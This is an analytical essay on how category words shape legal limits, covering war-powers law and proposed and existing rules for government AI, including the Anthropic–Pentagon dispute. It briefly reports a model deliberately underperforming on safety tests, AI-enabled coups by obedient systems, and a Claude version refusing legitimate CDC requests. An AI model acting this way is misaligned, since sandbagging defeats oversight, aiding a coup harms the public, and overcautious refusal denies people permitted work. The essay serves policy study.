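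Opponents of a war can also end up relying on these documents. No court had supplied a constitutional test for "war", so the members of Congress who sued Clinton over Kosovo offered the executive branch's own definition. An assistant attorney general had given it to four senators in 1994, when the executive was planning to intervene in Haiti.

Relying on precedent is defensible because it holds presidents of both parties to the same arguments, and because a lawyer who has to compare a new operation with old ones can sometimes say that the new one goes too far. But an administration chooses which comparisons to make and what to leave out, as Koh did with Lebanon in his testimony on Libya.

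Frankfurter's test was also stricter than this use of it, because it required an unbroken practice that was "never before questioned", and Congress has questioned the executive's readings several times. Frankfurter himself used a statute's debates and drafting history to find that Congress had opposed a power like the one Truman claimed. Anderson points out that executive lawyers have cited nonbinding resolutions supporting a president's use of force as evidence of consent. By the same logic, resolutions against a war should count as opposition.

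The concurrent resolution of June 2026 probably did not bind Trump, but it may have some legal value because later lawyers will find it harder to say that Congress accepted the Iran war. Congress's inability to override a veto is especially poor evidence of consent, since a majority may have voted against the operation. OLC can still give the resolution little weight, and a president who likes that advice has no reason to seek another opinion.

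### The cases nobody studies

The law is probably stronger than the record so far makes it look. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Obama prepared to bomb Syrian government targets and then asked Congress for authorization, though he maintained that he could act alone. Support was weak, neither chamber held a final vote, and the strikes did not happen. Syria instead agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan that Russia and the United States arranged.

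This was a real restraint, but it is weak evidence that the 60-day clock constrains presidents, since Obama was planning a short operation. Public opposition and the expectation that Congress should share responsibility for a new war probably mattered more. The War Powers Resolution may have helped sustain that expectation.

Administrations have shaped operations to fit their legal arguments, which is more direct evidence that the Resolution still matters. The argument Obama's lawyers made about Libya would have failed if he had sent ground troops. Anderson sees "conspicuous compliance" in the Iran ceasefire, and this is one reason he does not call the Resolution irrelevant in his article on the war's first 60 days.

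Presidents also nearly always send a report after a major use of force that becomes public, as Obama did on Libya and Trump on the boats and Iran. Even a vague report gives opponents dates, stated aims and sometimes useful concessions.

The larger problem is that people study the cases in which the law failed. Suppose officials consider 40 operations that might last more than 60 days. Lawyers persuade them to shorten 20 and abandon 10, and the other 10 continue past the deadline under a narrow reading of "hostilities". A historian who examines only those 10 will find evasion every time, even though the law affected 30 of the 40. Nobody knows the real numbers, because when a lawyer talks a president out of an operation, there is seldom a public record.

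Secrecy may hide operations that exceeded the limit just as well as operations that lawyers prevented, so the missing cases do not prove that the law usually works. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that the Resolution has not reliably stopped presidents who wanted to continue, but may often have influenced those who were undecided.

### What reformers would change

In July 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed the most thorough replacement for the War Powers Resolution, the *National Security Powers Act of 2021*. The bill would have repealed the resolution and written new triggers. Its definition of "hostilities" covers "any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces". The definition applies "irrespective of the domain", even if the force is remote or intermittent.

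| Subject | War Powers Resolution | 2021 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Start of hostilities | The president reports within 48 hours | The president needs authorization first, except to meet a sudden attack or an immediate threat of one |
| Deadline without authorization | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | 20 days, plus up to 10 to withdraw |
| Risk before any fighting | Circumstances "clearly" indicate imminent involvement | Hostilities are more likely than not |
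| People covered | "United States Armed Forces" | Also paramilitary personnel and contractors working for any agency |
| Authorizations | Must refer to the Resolution, with no required end date | Must name the enemy and mission, and expire within two years |

The bill would also have repealed the 2001 AUMF after 180 days. A separate House bill by James McGovern and Peter Meijer, the *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act*, would have amended the Resolution instead of replacing it. It would have changed the trigger for imminent fighting to "a serious risk of hostilities" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) and added automatic expiry dates and a cutoff of funds (Office of Rep. James McGovern). Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

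### Libya and the boats under the new definition

The Senate bill would plainly have covered the bombing of Libya. American forces used lethal force, and under the bill's definition it would not matter that many strikes came from drones, that they were infrequent, or that no American died. Libya had not attacked the United States, so Obama would have needed a vote before the first strike. Protect Democracy also concludes that the operation would have required authorization.

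It is less clear whether the bill would have covered Jeh Johnson's alternative, in which Americans only refueled allied aircraft and supplied intelligence. The bill covers help to foreign forces that are fighting only if the help makes the United States a party to the conflict, or is more likely than not to do so. An administration could have argued that refueling did neither, and lawyers would then have disputed the meaning of "party" instead of "hostilities".

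The boat strikes would also have been hostilities, because the bill counts force by Americans as well as force against them and covers actions anywhere outside the United States. The argument that American crews were out of danger would not have helped the administration. The administration would probably have relied on its claim that drug smuggling was an "armed attack", but the bill's exception requires an emergency in which waiting for Congress to vote would prevent an effective defense. It is hard to believe that one suspected smuggling boat created such an emergency, and even harder by the fifteenth strike in two months. Even if Congress had accepted the exception without authorizing the campaign, the strikes would have had to end by September 22, 2025, six weeks before the existing deadline.

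The bill also makes it harder to split a conflict into separate operations. To avoid asking Congress for authorization after an emergency, a president must certify that the forces have withdrawn and that the president does not intend to send them back. A president could still certify this, send forces back a month later and call the operation new, but Congress would at least have a false or broken statement to point to.

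### Objections to the reforms

The most serious objection is that a vote in Congress may take too long. In Libya the strikes began two days after the Security Council approved them, when Qadhafi's troops were close to Benghazi. The Senate bill has no exception for protecting foreign civilians, so many people could have died if it had been law and Congress had voted slowly. Its supporters can reply that the uprising had begun a month earlier and Congress could have debated intervening then. That is fair about Libya, but some massacres come with less warning.

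A broad definition also creates more work. One exchange of fire on a training mission could require a report and a request for authorization, unless the forces leave and the president certifies that they will not return. In a transcript published by Rev (2021), Murphy accepted that committees would be busier but argued that more public debate would prevent mistakes. But if Congress has to consider many trivial incidents, members may start approving everything in broad language, which would recreate the problem of the 2001 AUMF.

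The bill's new wording also creates new disputes, because it exempts covert action that the government intends to have only nonlethal effects. Officials planning a secret cyberattack on a power grid could say that they meant only to cut the power, not to cause deaths in hospitals. Anyone outside the operation would find it difficult to check what they intended.

A clearer definition would answer Silberman's complaint that judges have no standard to apply, but it would not give anyone standing to sue. Bridgeman has suggested that Congress grant standing by statute. That may not be enough for individual legislators, since the item veto law expressly allowed members to sue and the Supreme Court still held in *Raines* that they lacked standing. An automatic funding cutoff would be stronger, because officials who spend money without legal authority personally risk punishment. Even then, someone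 in the executive branch would first have to decide that hostilities had triggered the cutoff.

Expiry dates leave less to interpret. During the 2020 presidential campaign, Pete Buttigieg promised a three-year limit on any new authorization, as the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable* (2019) recounts. Under the Senate bill's two-year limit, the 2001 AUMF would have lapsed in September 2003 unless Congress renewed it. That was before al-Zarqawi pledged loyalty to bin Laden. But deadlock in Congress could end a campaign that most members supported, or Congress could renew the authorization every two years without much thought.

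A law limiting the president's war powers would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In May 2026, experts at Brookings doubted that a complete overhaul could pass soon. Bridgeman proposed putting smaller changes, such as a definition of "hostilities" and a much shorter time limit, into the annual defense bill. She also suggested delaying the start date so that members could vote for limits before knowing which party's president would have to obey them.

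## 2025 and 2026: Proposals to require approval for named uses of advanced AI

People drafting approval rules for advanced AI can still choose their words, while reformers of the War Powers Resolution have to replace a word that presidents have been interpreting for half a century. Researchers and members of Congress published several proposals for such AI rules between April 2025 and September 2026. Some would require approval for a kind of use, such as criminal investigation. Others would require it at a technical event, such as training a larger model, or once a system reaches a certain level of ability.

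### O'Keefe's default prohibition

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe made the fullest proposal based on kinds of use in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. Under his plan, Congress would name certain government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit AI, or specific types of AI, in them by default.

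The president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal before using a system in one of those functions, describing the system, its test results and safeguards, who could operate it and for what purposes. Congress could demand changes and would then vote on an ordinary law approving that one deployment. The law could allow some later modifications, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the software to a riskier purpose. It could also expire on a set date. The prohibition would still cover every system that Congress had not approved.

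This design avoids the problem that *INS v. Chadha* created for the War Powers Resolution. Congress would approve a system by ordinary law and could refuse by doing nothing, so the president could not veto a refusal. The president could still veto the law that set up the prohibition.

O'Keefe's main reason for the plan is that presidents now depend on soldiers and civil servants who have their own values, must obey the law and risk prosecution if they break it. An AI system built to obey would have none of those reasons to refuse an order, and a few such systems might eventually do the work of a whole department. O'Keefe therefore thinks Congress should examine their design about as seriously as the Senate examines a department's nominated head.

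He also doubts that Congress can write enough rules in advance. He had earlier argued that government AI should be designed to follow the law, but he concedes that a clever system could legally exploit gaps in the law. Members of Congress can judge a particular system more easily than they can foresee every choice its designers will make. This argument is persuasive, but Congress would still have to write the list of Protected Use Cases in advance.

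### Which uses would need approval

O'Keefe suggests four candidates for the list: criminal investigations, domestic intelligence-gathering and analysis, domestic military deployments, and prosecutions. His main example is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence, then looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. A malicious government could also use it to search for crimes by political opponents while ignoring those of its allies. Defendants find it hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

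O'Keefe warns that overly narrow categories would leave room for abuse, while overly broad ones would make the government less effective. Suppose a benefits agency wants AI to compare claims with tax records and flag likely fraud. If that counts as a criminal investigation, the agency needs an act of Congress to automate a routine audit. If it doesn't, several agencies could build most of the system he fears by calling each part an audit.

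O'Keefe does not name an official to decide whether a planned system falls into a category. Agency lawyers would probably decide first, but anyone who acted on their advice would take a personal risk. Federal employees who willfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them. He compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which bars federal employees from spending more than Congress has provided.

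The penalty for vendors is especially useful because a company has its own lawyers and may not share the administration's goals. But the word "willfully" would probably protect anyone who relied in good faith on a government legal opinion, and the Justice Department would decide whom to prosecute.

Congress would also approve some AI in advance. It would likely exempt "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilizing scale. It would likely also exempt testing and development, since the president can't describe a system to Congress until someone has built and tested it.

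These exemptions need definitions too. An agency could connect a dozen narrow tools into something that does a detective's job. O'Keefe recognizes that officials could abuse the testing exemption, but he calls defining it "a manageable legislative drafting task". That may be optimistic, because the most realistic test of a crime-finding system uses real records, and investigators will want to act on any real crime it finds.

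### Whether Congress could do the work

O'Keefe thinks the strongest objection to his plan is that it would give complex technical decisions to an unpopular and gridlocked Congress, which could cripple the government. He answers that he can hardly imagine the automation of the executive branch going well without more aggressive congressional oversight. He adds that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations.

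He would also create a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staffs and secure computers for examining classified systems. He concedes that such resources "are unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

This is a better argument that oversight is needed than that Congress can provide it. Still, it matters what happens when Congress fails to act. When Congress deadlocked over an authorization against the Islamic State in 2015, the bombing continued. Under O'Keefe's rule, a deadlock would keep AI out of the protected functions, although the government might also have to do without a system that most members wanted.

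### Forethought's rules against coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, shares O'Keefe's worry about replacing people with obedient systems. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could remove that need. Forethought recommends rules for legitimate government use, including that:

- government AI should not serve partisan interests,
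- the military should buy AI systems from multiple providers, and
- no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

These rules depend on how the government uses AI and who controls it. They mostly distribute authority rather than require approval for each use. Anyone with access to the contracts could check whether the military has several suppliers. "Partisan interests" is much harder to apply, because every administration describes its own priorities as the public's. What counts as "enough" would depend partly on what the rest of the military could do. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been sufficient for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

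In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power rushes to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. The robots have no clear guidance on which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that one person could not remove all of them. It cites government oversight and terms of service enforced by the technology itself as examples of more durable safeguards.

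### A board for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to reduce the risks if the US government brought AGI development into a single project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block key decisions. She suggests four checkpoints at which the project would need the board's consent:

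1. before it starts training a model,
2. after the main stage of training, before further training to refine the model,
3. before it uses the model internally, for example to speed up research, and
4. before it gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each one, technical staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. If the staff could not make that case, the project would stop there.

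These triggers are mostly technical events, which are easier to recognize than "hostilities". Engineers know when training starts, and a log can record when someone connects a model to a new network. Amounts of computing are less certain. For reporting requirements, Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power, and someone has to estimate those improvements. By her account, OpenAI's own policy called for new tests when effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's when it grew sixfold.

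Test results can also mislead the board, because a model may deliberately perform badly during testing. A dangerous system could therefore pass even if officials read the rule correctly.

The larger limitation is that a technical trigger reveals little about how people will use the system. The board could approve internal use for only some purposes, but Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others. She acknowledges that there is no bright line between the two. If officials wanted to use a model for forecasting, for example, the board could check how often the model made things up, but how adversaries would react to American forecasting is a strategic question. She also leaves concentrated power outside the paper's scope, though a model that passed every safety check could still help a president spy on opponents.

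### Bills on military AI

In Congress, the closest equivalent to O'Keefe's plan is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced in June. It would require the secretary of defense to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations "intended or reasonably likely to create effects" outside the department's own systems. The secretary could add other categories. Before the military used such an application in a real operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the application had met requirements such as testing and legal review.

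The cyber category is well drafted because it avoids the word "offensive", so a lawyer could not exempt an intrusion into a foreign network by calling it defensive. Lawyers could still dispute whether silent spying has "effects".

The approval process is weaker. The secretary would choose the approving official, who must rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so nobody outside the department would have to consent. Congress would normally get notice 15 days before the first use in each category. If the secretary found "extraordinary circumstances", notice could arrive up to 48 hours after deployment. Testing and experimentation in a controlled environment would not count as deployment, and the bill has no penalty clause.

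The bill would also ban some uses of AI, including selecting nuclear targets, many forms of tracking and profiling Americans at home, and most autonomous weapons. The surveillance ban has an exception for "force protection" against a specific, credible threat to people or facilities, which officials might use to justify monitoring protesters outside a base. The bill lists nuclear targeting both as a use that an official can approve and as a banned use. The ban presumably prevails, but the overlap should be fixed.

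For a banned autonomous weapon, the secretary could ask Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The approval would expire after three years. This is very close to O'Keefe's method. However, the bill prescribes wording for the resolution that identifies the weapon only by the date of the secretary's request, and the limits on the weapon's use would be in a classified annex. The public might therefore not learn what Congress had approved, much as it could not see the Pentagon's list of associated forces in 2013.

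Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had introduced a shorter bill in March, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would ban autonomous weapons from killing "without human authorization". The bill's text is looser, because it would allow lethal force with "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". A commander might claim to meet that standard by choosing where and when a weapon operates, without authorizing each attack.

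The secretary could also waive that limit for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that circumstances were extraordinary and that the weapon was no more likely than trained people to produce a result its commander did not intend. Congress would get notice within five days after each waiver. The bill allows no waiver of its limits on nuclear launches and domestic surveillance, but it sets no penalties for violating any of the limits.

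Slotkin's phrase about human judgment comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Her bill refers to the version "dated January 25, 2023". If a law referred to whichever version was current, the Pentagon could change its own legal limits by editing the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

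The Senate Armed Services Committee used the same phrase in its draft of the annual defense bill that month. Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The committee added some specifics, such as requiring a way for people to stop a weapon, but its limits on domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

An amendment to the defense bill published by the U.S. House (2026) would deny funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a law enforcement officer carried it out. The advantage of this test is that courts already apply it, but it may not cover data that the government buys.

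### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much broader bill, which they presented on September 23. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get the department's approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

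The bill's penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. People who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

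The bill's restrictions depend mostly on what a system can do. It would ban superintelligence and systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban could cover many existing chatbots, depending on how the department tested for deception.

| Proposal | What requires approval or is banned | Type of trigger | Who can approve |
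|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | AI in a Protected Use Case | Use | Congress, by ordinary law |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Partisan use, or one person directing too much military AI | Use and control | Relies mainly on distributed authority |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Training, internal use or wider permissions | Mostly a technical event | An expert board, by supermajority |
| Gillibrand's bill | "High-consequence" military uses | Use | A senior Pentagon official; Congress for otherwise banned autonomous weapons |
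| Slotkin's bill | Nuclear launch, domestic monitoring, some lethal autonomous force | Use | The secretary of defense, for autonomous weapons only |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI; superintelligence and its precursors | Ability, then public release | The new department for advanced AI; nobody for superintelligence |

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

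OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay, and the humans in the comparison could be average workers or experts.

ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, would not call Astra AGI (Ganglani, *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*, 2026). Some Australian specialists also rejected the AGI claim (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Before the release, no regulator had to decide whether Astra was AGI, because the US government's review of it was voluntary (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

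"AGI" was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had that contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI could therefore use the word to promote its product without legal consequence. If a law restricted AGI, the company would have a strong reason to argue that the same product was not AGI.

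"Superintelligence" is no clearer. People generally use it for AI that goes beyond AGI, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Because matching people is enough, the ban would cover AGI too. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

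Astra might already meet the "match or exceed" test. OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result about prime numbers. But press accounts describe a higher threshold. Cappelletti and Roll Call describe a ban on AI that "exceeds" human cognition, and MeriTalk uses "surpass". In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders described a still higher threshold, a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Astra would probably not meet that description. Depending on which wording became law, the bill could ban a product already on sale or apply only to systems that nobody has built.

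Trump made the term even less precise that month by saying he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. A president can call AI "superintelligence" in a speech and still argue in court that no existing system meets the legal definition.

A rule based on use avoids some of this argument. If the Justice Department used Astra to choose whom to investigate, O'Keefe's prohibition could apply whether or not Astra was AGI. His exemption for narrow AI would still require a judgment about what a system can do. That judgment would be easy to make about Astra, which nobody is likely to call narrow, but harder to make about a system trained only on police records.

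## 2023 to 2026: Disputes over category words in AI rules already in use

Congress has not passed O'Keefe's plan or the other approval bills, so their wording is untested. But a few AI rules that depend on category words are already in use, including a supplier's contract terms, a city hiring law and a federal memorandum. The party that each rule restricts usually decides first whether the rule applies.

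### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The version for national security customers had looser terms than the commercial one. By January 2026, those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

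In the lawsuit that followed, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Pentagon staff therefore already decided for themselves whether a task counted as "mass surveillance", and Anthropic would probably never have learned of a mistake.

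In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

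Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that in a surveillance task it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

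The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That would have been an approval trigger with a private company as the approver. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

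This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. But "lawful" isn't a neutral standard either, because when the law is unclear, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what it allows. They had approved both the boat strikes and the raid on Caracas. The War Powers Resolution might not restrain an autonomous weapon, since administrations have argued that force is not "hostilities" if it puts no American at risk.

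### When purchased location data counts as surveillance

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of location records for 50 million American phones from a data broker. It asks an AI model to find everyone who attended certain protests, then work out where they live and whom they meet. Most people would call this mass surveillance.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 probably would not cover the government's purchase of a file that a data broker already holds. The act regulates "electronic surveillance", which it defines mainly by how the government gets information, for example by intercepting a call or installing a listening device. Buying a file involves neither. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but it did not rule on purchases. The Defense Intelligence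 Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data that anyone can buy.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls this the "data broker loophole" and recommends closing it. The loophole mattered less when analysts had to go through the records themselves, because nobody had the staff to follow millions of people. An AI model removes that limit without any change to the statute, much as drones removed the risk to pilots without any change to the War Powers Resolution.

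Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Pentagon could run this search if its lawyers found no law against it. Anthropic's terms would probably have prohibited it, although the two sides could have argued about how many people a search must cover to count as "mass" surveillance. It would have been harder to tell whether the terms prohibited a search for 200 named people in the same data.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic and accepted "all lawful purposes". The contract language it published barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI announced a further clause under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic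 surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

That clause covers the location data directly, so on this point it is better drafted than a general ban on "mass surveillance". Its weakness is the word "intentionally". An agency could search the same 50 million records for foreign agents, collect details about thousands of Americans in the process, and say it had not intended to monitor them.

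The contract dispute is mostly evidence of honest ambiguity, because the two sides disagreed openly about whether to use the ordinary meaning of "surveillance" or the legal one. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon ran a search like this on Claude and called it something else, but such evidence would be hard to find because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### "Supply chain risk" in two courts

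Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The designation relied on a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. Michael wrote the memorandum applying this definition to Anthropic. He argued that the company, by insisting on restrictive terms, "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the definition.

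Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures on March 26. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and her separate order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

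In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the 2010 law was aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not one. She warned that the law's limits on the secretary would be meaningless if a supplier counted as an adversary for being stubborn. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The record gave her good reason to doubt the government's explanation. Michael's risk memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations call for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one was written by Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude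 was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a likely saboteur.

The government also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael said Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that the company might put something harmful into a future update. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do that.

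Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018, under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

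That danger is real. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because its safeguards were not built for the agency's work. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a refusal during a battle could get people killed. Still, a limit that a supplier has disclosed and the buyer can test for is different from sabotage. At the argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

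The two laws define the same phrase differently, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. The 2018 law covers what "any person" might do, not only an adversary, and includes manipulation of a product as well as sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson still dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic fit that definition.

Neither case was over in early December. After Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a basis for this, because the second designation was still in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the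 ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

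Among these AI disputes, the designation under the 2010 law is the best evidence of evasion by definition. Hegseth wanted to punish a supplier, and officials then stretched a power meant for use against saboteurs to do so. The evidence is weaker for the 2018 law, because its wording is broader and an appeals court has approved its use.

Unlike the judges in the war powers cases, both courts ruled on what the disputed words meant, and they did so within seven months. Anthropic could sue because it had lost business. A person whose location appeared in a secret database would find it much harder to show an injury, so the outcome is better evidence about rules that affect suppliers than about rules that protect the public.

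### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in employment decisions.

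The city's regulations define that phrase narrowly. It covers only cases where the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrides conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives a résumé score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a writing test 25 percent. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, although the software may reject nearly the same people. Many employers don't use fixed weights, so a manager can sincerely say that the score was only one consideration.

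In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested how much the law had made public by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Some employers probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one that the regulations did not cover, posted a report where the students did not find it, or ignored the law. An outsider finds no report in any of these cases, which is why the study's title refers to "null compliance" and not to violations. To measure evasion, researchers would need to know what software each employer used and how much weight its managers gave the results.

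The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. The low number is unsurprising because applicants who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

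The comparison is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of evasion. The auditors used largely the same kind of public information as the city but found far more possible violations, so the city could have improved enforcement without rewriting the definition. Those violations were not proven, however, and the narrow definition would still have given many of these employers an honest defense.

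### The federal "high-impact" category

Federal agencies also classify their own AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum that sets extra requirements for "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

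"Principal basis" raises the same difficulty as the New York definition. An agency might use AI to rank 100,000 benefit claims by likelihood of fraud and have investigators look only at the top 1,000. The agency could say that the investigators make every decision, even though the ranking determined which claimants they investigated.

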